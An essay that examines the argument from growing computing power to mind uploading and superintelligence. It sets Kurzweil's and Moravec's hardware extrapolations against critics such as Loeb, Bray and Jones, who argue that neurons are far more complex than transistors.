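# Extrapolating Computing Power and Comparing Brains with Computers: Two Objections to Arguments for Mind Uploading and Superintelligence

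## The argument from computing power and the two objections to it

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain and running a simulation of it that behaves as that brain would. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain. People who expect either have often argued from the growth of computing power. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, then extrapolate from past improvements in computers to predict the year in which computers will exceed that amount. Critics object first that the growth cannot continue indefinitely, and second that nobody can measure a brain in the units of a digital circuit, because a nerve cell does far more than an electronic switch.

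Comparisons of this kind are nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote *The Computer and the Brain* for a lecture series at Yale in 1956. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, a page in an online history of mathematics, illness kept him from delivering the lectures, and the unfinished manuscript was published in 1958, after his death. Von Neumann judged the nervous system to be digital at first sight, then discussed the chemical and mechanical aspects of a nerve impulse, so his book already contains both sides of the later dispute.

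### The terms

A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage at one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. Engineers design it to be either fully on or fully off. They wire a few transistors together to make a gate, which performs a simple logical operation, and combine gates to do arithmetic. A modern chip has billions of transistors.

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When the combined effect of these signals is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the pulse usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones says the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses.

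Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine completes each second. Earlier authors count "operations" or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The differences between these units are small compared with the disagreement about the brain's computing power.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, first plotted the trend in 1965, when the doubling took one year, and changed the figure to two years in 1975. Many writers instead quote eighteen months. Moore (2003) explained in *Keynote Transcript* that this figure came from an Intel colleague, who had converted the law into processor performance, which improved somewhat faster than the number of components.

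An argument about brains, though, depends on price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. It can rise even after transistors stop shrinking, for instance if manufacturers stack circuits in layers or make the same chip more cheaply. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) proposed restating Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, at a time when density and speed still rose together. On that reading, showing that transistors cannot get much smaller is not enough to show that the growth is over.

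### The argument in steps

Written out, the standard argument runs as follows.

1. The computing speed that a given sum of money buys grows exponentially.
2. A human brain is worth N FLOP/s: a computer of that speed could do what the brain does.
3. Computers will therefore reach N by a date that anyone can calculate.
4. By that date, or soon after, people will have either the software for human-level intelligence or a brain scan good enough to run.
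5. Human-level machines or uploads will therefore exist at around that time.
6. Superintelligence will follow soon afterwards.

Published versions of the argument differ mainly in their numbers. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute one version to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In this version, cheap hardware exceeds the brain's computing power within several decades and the software follows within another two, so human-level AI arrives before 2060. The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives a shorter version, in which computing power doubles every year and a half, computers match the brain's 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s in 20 to 30 years, and the software follows soon after.

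The fourth premise covers two quite different goals, uploading a person and building a machine as capable as a person. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) lists four conditions for uploading: enough computing power to simulate the brain at sufficient resolution, a project with enough money to buy it, a machine that can scan a whole human brain at that resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. The second goal does not require the scanner and may not require most of the neuroscience.

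The meaning of N depends on the goal. For uploading, N is the computing power needed to simulate one brain in enough detail to preserve that person's behaviour. For AI, it is the computing power needed to run some program that performs as well as people do, which might be far less. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks. His figure is therefore not an estimate of N for uploading.

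The last step needs a separate argument because a machine equal to a person is not yet a superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The usual argument for expecting one is that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design an even better successor, which could then do the same. Bostrom adds an easier route for uploads. An upload run on a faster computer would think faster than any human, and he classes this as a weak form of superintelligence even if its other abilities are unchanged.

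### Where the objections land

Critics who say that the growth must end deny premise 1, and without that premise the date in step 3 no longer follows. Critics who say that neurons are not transistors deny premise 2. For example, Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, grants that chips may soon hold as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but replies that each neuron handles information in a vastly more complex way than one transistor. For uploading, this second objection also bears on premise 4. If a person's memories depend on the state of particular molecules, a map of the connections between neurons will not capture them, however fast the computer is.

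The second objection has a mild form, that N is much larger than the optimists suppose, and a severe form, that no N exists because FLOP/s is the wrong unit. The severe form is harder to defend than it looks. If the brain obeys known physics, and a computer can approximate that physics as closely as anyone likes, then some N exists, even if reaching it means simulating molecules. (A few thinkers, including the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that any ordinary computer could do this.) Jones thinks that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, and he concludes that it lies beyond any foreseeable advance in computing. His conclusion relies on both objections, because it assumes that N is very large and that computing power will not grow enough to reach it.

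Neither objection has much to do with software, which critics of the hardware argument usually focus on, according to Sandberg (2010) in *Why early singularities are softer*, since a fast computer does not come with instructions for making it intelligent. Chalmers agrees that software is the bigger bottleneck and considers hardware extrapolation a poor guide to dates. His own argument for human-level AI does not use a growth curve. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it "before long" (by which he means within centuries), and that an emulation would count as AI. The growth curve therefore mostly supplies a date, and refuting it would not affect Chalmers's argument, which allows for a longer timeline.

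### Growth without end and growth far enough

Moore told the same conference that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever." Nobody in this debate seriously disputes this. Bostrom himself points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain volume only as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually exceeds.

One version of the argument does require endless growth. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the latest machines. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers describes this "speed explosion" and says that physics forbids it, taken literally. He adds that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near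 the physical limits, so machines might still far exceed its speed before reaching them.

The standard argument requires computing power to grow only as far as N, plus whatever margin superintelligence needs. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. His lower figure for the brain, 10^14, was six doublings away, and his upper figure, 10^17, was sixteen. He thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years and that longer forecasts would have to rest on direct study of what is physically feasible. To refute the argument, a critic must show that this exponential growth will end, or slow badly, before it reaches N, not just that all exponential growth ends eventually. Whether it will depends on how large N is.

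### What an error in N costs

If computers now perform C operations per second at a given price, and that speed doubles every T years, the wait until they reach N is

T × log₂(N / C) years.

If C is 10^9 FLOP/s, roughly a desktop computer at the turn of the century, and N is 10^16, the gap is a factor of ten million. Closing it takes about 23 doublings, or 35 years at 18 months each. If the critics are right about neurons and the brain needs 10^21, the requirement is 100,000 times larger, which adds about 17 doublings, or 25 years.

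An error of that size is plausible. Bostrom took his lower figure from Moravec, who scaled up from the retina. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to model brain tissue neuron by neuron, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times the lower figure.

The cost of the error depends heavily on the pace, as the same sum shows for other doubling times.

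| Doubling time | Years from 10^9 to 10^16 | Extra years if the brain needs 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 | 17 |
| 18 months | 35 | 25 |
| 2 years | 47 | 33 |
| 5 years | 116 | 83 |

At the fast growth rates that writers in the 1990s saw, an error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date of matching it by a generation at most. At five years per doubling, the shift is a lifetime, which matters to anyone hoping to be uploaded personally. If growth stops, the error can determine whether matching the brain ever becomes affordable. If price-performance levels off at 10^18 FLOP/s for the price of that first desktop, the same money buys a hundred times the computing power needed to match a brain equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s, but matching one equivalent to 10^21 remains a thousand times too expensive. A rich enough project could still buy a thousand machines, but it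 could not keep doubling its budget every 18 months.

Sandberg's 2014 model gives rough estimates of this for uploading. He generated 100,000 scenarios, randomly drawing the level of detail a simulation would need and a budget between a million and a billion dollars. He then fitted past computing data with S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. In 20% of the scenarios, the hardware never became good enough. With an older set of computing data, the share was 51%. A pure exponential would eventually reach any finite requirement, but using one moved the median arrival from 2064 to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole record rises more slowly than the recent trend. Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses, so the percentages deserve little weight, though the contrast between the two kinds of curve does not depend on them.

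The two objections are stronger together than separately. If a critic says only that neurons are complicated, the optimist can reply that another 25 years of growth will make up the difference. The optimist can also answer a critic who says only that growth must end, by replying that it will end well above the brain's computing power. Neither reply works when a critic makes both objections, because a larger N requires more growth and a lower limit allows less of it.

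### Three positions

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil hold that computing power will grow for long enough, and that the brain's computing requirement is modest enough, to make forecasts of when machines will match it meaningful. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap, sufficiently powerful machines in the 2020s. Critics such as Loeb, Jones and the biologist Dennis Bray hold that the brain's molecular and developmental complexity invalidates the comparison with computers, and some critics add that the growth is running out anyway. On a third view, AI needs neither endless growth nor a copied brain, so superintelligence could arrive even if much of what the critics say about neurons is true.

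The second and third positions are at least partly compatible. In *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray (2011) thought science was still in "the dark ages" in reproducing a working human brain, but he also expected that within a decade machines could match human performance at any specified intellectual task.

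## The case for extrapolating computing power

People can extrapolate computing power without believing that transistors will shrink forever. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He still expected computing to keep getting cheaper, because its price had been falling since long before chips existed.

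### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits.

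Each paradigm follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as the technology nears its limit. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers eventually could not shrink further while keeping the vacuum. Transistors then replaced them. If a new S-curve starts whenever an old one flattens, the whole series keeps rising. In Kurzweil's data the growth even sped up, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. For the sixth paradigm he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, and he estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

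Kurzweil explains the pattern by the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so each advance helps speed up later ones. Computing also becomes more useful as it gets cheaper, so people spend more on improving it. He thinks returns accelerate in every evolutionary process, including biological evolution, and finds the same kind of growth in DNA sequencing, data storage and communications.

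He gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing speed per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, whose solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(kt), the second equation becomes dW/dt = b·e^(kt)·V, and the rate of growth itself then grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly than his equations imply, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.) The fitted curve is

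log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

which gives about 10^-5 for 1900, 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000 and 10^16 for 2023.

The model shows how feedback could produce such a curve, but it is not independent evidence that the curve will continue. Its first equation assumes that each new piece of knowledge adds as much speed as the last. Kurzweil considers this conservative, arguing that separate inventions multiply one another's effects. But if good ideas become harder to find, each new piece of knowledge adds less speed than the last, and the growth rate falls over time.

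### Moravec's argument and the dates

Moravec had made a similar case three years earlier with more machines, graphing 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Speed per dollar at first rose a thousandfold every twenty years, and by the 1990s it was on course to do so every ten. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that, but he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to match the brain's power before 2030.

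Moravec's best evidence is that earlier predictions of an end to the growth in computing power were wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published many articles warning that the limit was near. They noted that the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. They also warned that each component contained so few impurity atoms that chance variation would soon spoil most components, and that chips would soon produce more heat than anyone could remove. Engineers then switched to light of shorter wavelength, placed the impurities more precisely, lowered the voltages and improved the insulation and heat sinks, and progress sped up. Many of these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. Moravec saw the same worries return in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres, and expected engineers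 to overcome them again.

He also argued that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to its researchers. By his account, AI stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because the computers available to most AI projects stayed at about 1 MIPS. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their largest machines to it, and chess programs improved from very weak play to world-champion level.

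The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought computing power limited progress in those fields. They had picked problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and progress on such problems need not follow hardware at all. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous stored knowledge, with computing power as the "pacing factor" for the time being. He sketched a model in which a thousand researchers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a hundred times the computing power each would have adequate machines by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error in the time. He thus conceded that hardware sets only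 the earliest date for AI and that the work might take longer.

Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and drew more dates from his curve.

| Forecast | Machine | Required speed (per second) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computer | 10^14, one brain | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Supercomputer | 2 × 10^16, one brain | By 2010 |
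| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 of computing | 2 × 10^16, one brain | About 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One cent of computing | 2 × 10^16, one brain | About 2037 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 of computing | 2 × 10^26, all human brains | About 2049 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One cent of computing | 2 × 10^26, all human brains | About 2059 |

The dates from 2000 onwards are based on the simple calculations of a neural network, which Kurzweil took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He thought this difference brought the dates forward by about six years.

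The table omits his two best-known dates. He has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. He puts the "Singularity", when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence many millions of times, at about 2045. According to a reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he got the 2045 date largely by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to greatly disrupt human society. The date depends as much on that guess as on the extrapolation, and no measurement of a brain could confirm the guess.

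In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and proposes to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He thought that scanning a frozen brain in thin slices was already feasible, though slow, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan living brains from inside their capillaries.

### Kurzweil's replies to his critics

In a chapter on objections in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) discusses the "criticism from Malthus", named after the economist who argued that population growth must outrun its resources. The usual example is the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil grants that computing must also reach a limit, but calculates that the limit is very high. A one-kilogram computer contains about 10^25 atoms and could store about 10^27 bits. If each bit can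 change state 10^15 times a second, the computer performs 10^42 calculations per second. He assumes that it avoids overheating by using reversible logic, which recycles most of the energy instead of releasing it as heat. A computer that could run hot might be up to 10^8 times faster.

If the physics is right, the brain's requirement is far below this ceiling. Kurzweil's estimate for one brain is 26 orders of magnitude below it, and even a brain that needed 10^21 calculations per second would be 21 orders below. The ceiling does refute the accelerating version of his curve. Extended past 2023, his 2001 formula gives 10^42 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2078 and 10^58 in 2100. At his own limits, the 2100 computer would weigh 10^16 kilograms, or 10^8 if it ran hot. He nonetheless wrote that the trends would continue "at least through this next century". His forecast for matching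 the brain needs the curve to hold for only a few decades, so it does not depend on that claim.

A high upper limit on computing power also does not establish whether anyone can build such machines, what they would cost, or how soon they could be built. Kurzweil relies on the historical record to answer those questions.

He gives two answers to the "criticism from analog processing", which holds that the brain works with continuous quantities and a computer only with ones and zeros. First, engineers can build analog machines too. A transistor is an analog device that becomes digital only when a circuit compares its output with a threshold, and the engineer Carver Mead had made silicon circuits modelled on those of mammalian neurons. Second, a digital computer can simulate an analog process to any accuracy by using numbers with enough digits. The second answer works well against critics who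 say that no amount of digital computing could equal a brain, but it is much weaker against those who say that the amount is very large, because more digits and finer time steps require more computing.

The "criticism from the complexity of neural processing" is closer to what most biologists object to. Kurzweil quotes the zoologist Thomas Ray, who argued that the brain's structure and life support cannot be separated from its handling of information. For instance, the blood that feeds the brain also carries hormones that affect its processing. Kurzweil also quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who listed molecular processes that change how neurons respond and concluded that the neuron is not a separate level of computing. Kurzweil replies that mathematical models can include such effects. Hormones, he says, change slowly and alter many synapses at once, so they add little to the computing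 a simulation needs. He adds that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions, and that Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system used far less computing than the neurons it imitated.

Kurzweil's more original reply draws on the size of the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes. He thinks it would compress to between 30 and 100 million because so much of it is repetitive. Describing the state of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, so most of the detail must come from random growth and experience. The cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons, yet a small number of genes specify its four basic cell types, and the rest is repetition with random variation. Kurzweil compares this to the way a formula of a few symbols generates the endlessly intricate picture called the Mandelbrot set.

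The formula for the Mandelbrot set is tiny, but drawing the set in fine detail takes a great deal of computing. Similarly, a small genome limits how much design information engineers would have to discover, but not the FLOP/s needed to run the result. The genome's small size is therefore a good argument for AI, because a learning system as capable as a newborn's brain might have a fairly compact design. It doesn't help the case for uploading, because the person to be copied consists largely of information added by experience, which Kurzweil himself estimates is at least a hundred million times larger than the design.

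If his other arguments fail, Kurzweil can still appeal to the growth rate of computing power. Discussing a theory that structures inside neurons called microtubules perform quantum computing, he calculated how long he would have to wait for enough computing power if they made each neuron a thousand, a million or a billion times more complex. His figures assume accelerating growth, and the waits would be considerably longer at a constant rate.

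| Brain figure too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Delay if speed per dollar doubles every 16 months | Delay if it doubles every 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 9 years | 13 years | 21 years |
| A million | 17 years | 27 years | 42 years |
| A billion | 24 years | 40 years | 63 years |

Moravec's forecasts show how falling computer costs can offset an underestimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that his estimate for the brain rose from 10^12 operations per second in 1974 to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the target by 2020 or 2030. A decade later the target was ten times higher and the forecast was for a $1,000 computer, but he still expected it by about 2030 because costs had fallen faster than he had assumed.

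### The curve in 2024, and how its points were chosen

The table's doubling time of sixteen months comes from Kurzweil's more recent book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Kurzweil traces the trend back to the 1880s, expects it to outlast the transistor, and keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045. He stresses that the Singularity is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite.

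The new graph no longer shows acceleration. It shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. His 2001 formula would have given a rise of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, twenty times what he now reports. In an interview with Science Friday, he said the graph runs from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion at the latest reading. Even without acceleration, this is an extraordinary record, with computing power per dollar doubling every nineteen months on average for more than eighty years.

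Other people measure slower growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil against such figures by arguing that his longer trend held from 1900 through 2023.

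Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of machines. Kurzweil titles his graph "best achieved" price-performance. A lecturer presenting an earlier version, in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), explained that the dots show the leading machines of their day and that other products would fall below them. Plotting only the leaders makes sense for someone who wants to know what the best buy will be, but it leaves the author some freedom to decide which machines count, especially in the early decades, when there were few.

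Hutter accepts the extrapolation but warns about this. He calls Kurzweil "a master of producing exponential, double exponential, and singular plots" and, crediting the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, warns readers to beware of how the data were selected. Hutter's own extrapolation is more conditional. He thinks Moore's law could hold for many more decades, as long as people want more computing, before anyone builds "computronium", the best computer physics allows per unit of matter. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people lose the will to continue, though he doesn't consider this very likely.

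Selection of machines cannot explain the whole curve. Moravec's larger sample included many mediocre computers and its curve still bent upwards, and no choice of data points could by itself produce a rise of sixteen orders of magnitude. Selection of the technology itself is subtler and harder to rule out. Kurzweil acknowledges in the Edge piece that transportation is at the top of its S-curve. Anyone who compares many technologies and extrapolates the one that has grown longest will find an impressive record, whether or not its growth is about to end.

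### Whether past changes of technology predict the next

The five paradigms involved four changes, and a successor arrived each time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of successes, gives a probability of five in six that the next change will also succeed. But the rule assumes repeated trials of the same kind, and these are four events in the history of one industry, which Kurzweil identified after the fact. He compares his forecasts with the physics of gases, in which the path of one molecule is unpredictable but the whole gas behaves regularly because it contains an enormous number of molecules. The comparison has some force within a paradigm, where many firms and inventors compete, but little for a sequence of four changes between paradigms.

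No fifth replacement has occurred since 2001. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over in the 2010s, but in 2024 he still described the transistor's successors as future technologies. Computing continued to get cheaper because engineers kept improving integrated circuits. Like Moravec's story of the 1970s, this supports Kurzweil's view that warnings of an imminent end to this progress are unreliable, but it gives no new evidence about whether a replacement will arrive once those improvements run out.

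The reasons for earlier changes in computing technology are better evidence than the number of changes. Buyers would pay for faster machines, machines were still far from physical limits, and the next technology already worked somewhere before the old one stopped improving. The first two conditions still hold. The third has to be checked for each candidate, and a device that works in a laboratory is still far from being cheaper than a mature chip. Even if a new technology succeeds, computing power may not keep growing at the old rate, which Kurzweil's dates depend on.

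How much this matters depends on how much computing power it takes to match the brain. At 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, which is slightly more than Moravec's estimate for the brain and about 150 times less than Kurzweil's. Reaching Kurzweil's estimate would take seven more doublings, or ten to fifteen years at the two rates in the table, and improving existing kinds of chip might be enough. If matching the brain takes 10^21 calculations per second, getting there would require 23 doublings, or 30 to 48 years, and the forecast would depend much more on a sixth paradigm that nobody has yet brought to market.

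## The critics' case: growth ends and neurons are not transistors

Loeb, Bray and Jones spend little time on the future of chips and object mainly to the figure for the brain. (Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, attacks both the growth of hardware and the usual figures for the brain.)

The figure for the brain's computing power often comes from a calculation that the science journalist John Horgan describes in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. A brain has perhaps a quadrillion synapses, and each handles about ten pulses a second. If each pulse counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^16 operations per second.

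In 2012 the journal *Nature* printed four short pieces, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Demis Hassabis and others, on whether engineers should model machines on the brain. Brooks traced the comparison between brains and computers back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts noted that a neuron either fires or does not, and modelled networks of neurons as circuits of logic gates. Researchers have since modelled brains and computers on each other, and Brooks thinks this habit has kept them from finding better models of either.

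Horgan gives two reasons to distrust the multiplication. First, nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which pulses represent perceptions and memories. Early experiments suggested that only the rate of firing matters. If timing matters too, the sequences 010101 and 100011 carry different messages despite having the same number of pulses. Second, the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that the brain also processes information at scales above and below the neuron, for example through genes and hormones. If so, its real power could be many orders of magnitude greater.

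Rose also offers a thought experiment, in which a "cerebroscope" records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus come down the street. He argues that the recording could not reveal what he feels, because his reaction depends on his whole history, including the time a bus almost ran him over as a child. Horgan concludes that nobody could extract a mind from its brain and move it elsewhere. But the thought experiment is about interpreting a brain, and uploading only requires running one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that researchers could know every component of a brain, and how each responds to its neighbours, without understanding how the components produce a thought. If the near miss still affects Rose, it has left some trace in his present brain. An uploader would have to record that trace but would not need to interpret it.

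### Loeb's receding target

Loeb grants that technology is growing exponentially and adds that neuroscience is too. Loeb thinks advances in neuroscience mostly reveal how much more of the brain there is to copy, while optimists welcome them because they should make copying easier.

Loeb compares computing and neuroscience to rockets and astronomy. As propeller planes gave way to jets and then to rockets, science-fiction writers extrapolated to people colonising the whole universe. Over the same years, astronomers learned that the solar system lies far from the centre of a very large galaxy, and then that there are billions of galaxies, some of them almost as far away as light could have travelled since the universe began. Spacecraft have now passed the edge of the solar system, but the known universe has grown far faster than their range. Loeb says the known complexity of the brain has grown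 in the same way. While futurologists counted transistors, neuroscientists found many types of neuron, different kinds of computation in different parts of the nervous system, and genetic programmes of development whose complexity they are only beginning to see. He expects engineers eventually to build electronic neurons that resemble real ones as scientists understand them today. By then, he thinks, scientists will be trying to work out which of many subtler details matter.

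A weakness of the comparison is that people who want to copy a brain have a fixed target. A brain's complexity stays the same when estimates of it change. Likewise, the discovery of other galaxies did not move the Moon farther away, and astronauts landed there in 1969 while the known universe was still growing.

Still, rising estimates do delay forecasts. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the 1990s, or about one doubling every three years. If computing speed per dollar doubles every two years while the estimate doubles every three, the gap between them shrinks by one doubling every six years, a third of the pace expected with a fixed estimate. If the estimate rose as fast as computing power, the predicted date would get a year later every year.

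I doubt that anyone could show the estimate will keep rising like that, and Loeb doesn't try.

The estimate also has an upper bound, because no simulation needs to model more than every molecule in the brain. A newly discovered detail raises the estimate only if a copy has to include that detail. For example, a synapse might contain a hundred unknown proteins that keep it alive but don't affect how it processes signals.

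### Bray's synapse

Bray thinks a great many such details matter. A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and he calls it fatuous to represent all that with a single line of code. Such a model leaves out how molecules are made and replaced, and how the synapse grows and shrinks as an animal learns. It also leaves out hormones, oxygen, blood flow and the glial cells that surround neurons.

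The computing power a simulation needs depends on how many variables it has and how often they change, not on the length of its code, since one line can update any number of variables. Suppose a model tracks the amounts of 500 kinds of protein at every synapse. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it has 5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 variables. Updating each a thousand times a second, at one operation per update, takes 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 operations per second. This is 2,500 to 25,000 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, or 11 to 15 extra doublings. On these assumptions, including Bray's proteins would delay a forecast by a few decades at recent rates of improvement. To rule out a copy, Bray would have to show either that computing power will stop growing before then or that tracking amounts of protein is not enough to copy a brain.

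He also argues that a living brain takes years of growth and learning to mature, and that without something equivalent, even a huge and fast network would be "just another electric doll." This is a good objection to wiring up a generic brain from a textbook. It has less force against uploading, because a scan of an adult would record the results of that person's development. But the upload would still have to keep learning. Jones argues in *The Utopia of the Machines*, a review of Hanson's book about a society of uploads, that this requires an accurate molecular model of how brains change, which he considers an even bigger task than the scan.

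### Jones and the phone processor

Jones has the most developed argument of the three. *Your mind will not be uploaded* assumes only known physics and accepts that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike any that people have built.

He asks whether anyone can simulate the processor in a mobile phone. A sceptical physicist might say no. Every processor differs from every other at the atomic level, and a quantum-mechanical simulation of so many atoms is hopelessly large. Yet engineers simulate processors routinely, before the factory has made a single one. They can do so because a processor has three levels of description:

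1. At the bottom, electrons and ions move through semiconductors and insulators.
2. Above that, transistors pass more or less current depending on the voltage, and wires join them into circuits.
3. At the top, the circuits carry out logical operations on ones and zeros.

Engineers give transistors clear thresholds, so many different atomic arrangements produce the same behaviour. A gate that receives a slightly weak "one" puts out a full-strength "one", so small physical differences don't build up. Anyone who knows the top level, which Jones calls a digital abstraction layer, can therefore predict the outputs and ignore the levels below. This layer also lets a program run on different hardware. An essay in The New Atlantis gives the example of a simple computer that stores symbols on a tape, where the program runs the same way whether the symbols are magnetic or painted in different colours.

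Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect such a layer in it. He also points out that a brain's activity constantly alters its physical structure by strengthening synapses and changing connections. Neuroscientists have good equations for the pulse in an axon and workable models of synapses, but the numbers in the synapse models differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain learns. A modeller would have to measure them all or work them out from the molecules.

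Jones's main biological claim is that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. Proteins change shape in response to their surroundings. Some open a pore in the cell membrane when the voltage across it changes, others release chemicals at a synapse, and longer chains of such changes strengthen or weaken the synapse to form a memory. Jones cites a 1995 paper in which Bray showed that a single protein can act as a logic gate, because the presence or absence of one chemical determines whether the protein produces another. Circuits of such proteins let an amoeba pursue food without any neurons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical signals over long distances. On this view, a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, is necessary for an upload but far from sufficient, because the uploader also needs to know where the relevant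 molecules are, how many there are, and what state each is in.

Jones repeated in a 2016 article for The Conversation that no computer could simulate all this molecule by molecule. He gives no figure, but a rough estimate shows that he is right if every molecule matters. A brain contains about 3 × 10^25 water molecules, and programs that simulate molecular motion usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. At one operation per molecule per step, the total is 3 × 10^40 operations per second. Since $1,000 now buys about 10^14 operations per second, reaching that total would take some 88 more doublings, or about 185 years at 2.1 years each. Real simulations need many operations per molecule, which would push the total towards 10^42, the physical ceiling that Kurzweil calculated for a one-kilogram computer.

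### Whether a brain needs a designer to have layers

Jones gives a good reason not to expect the brain to have a level of clean ones and zeros. But an upload only needs some level, digital or not, at which a model can predict behaviour well without including any smaller-scale detail.

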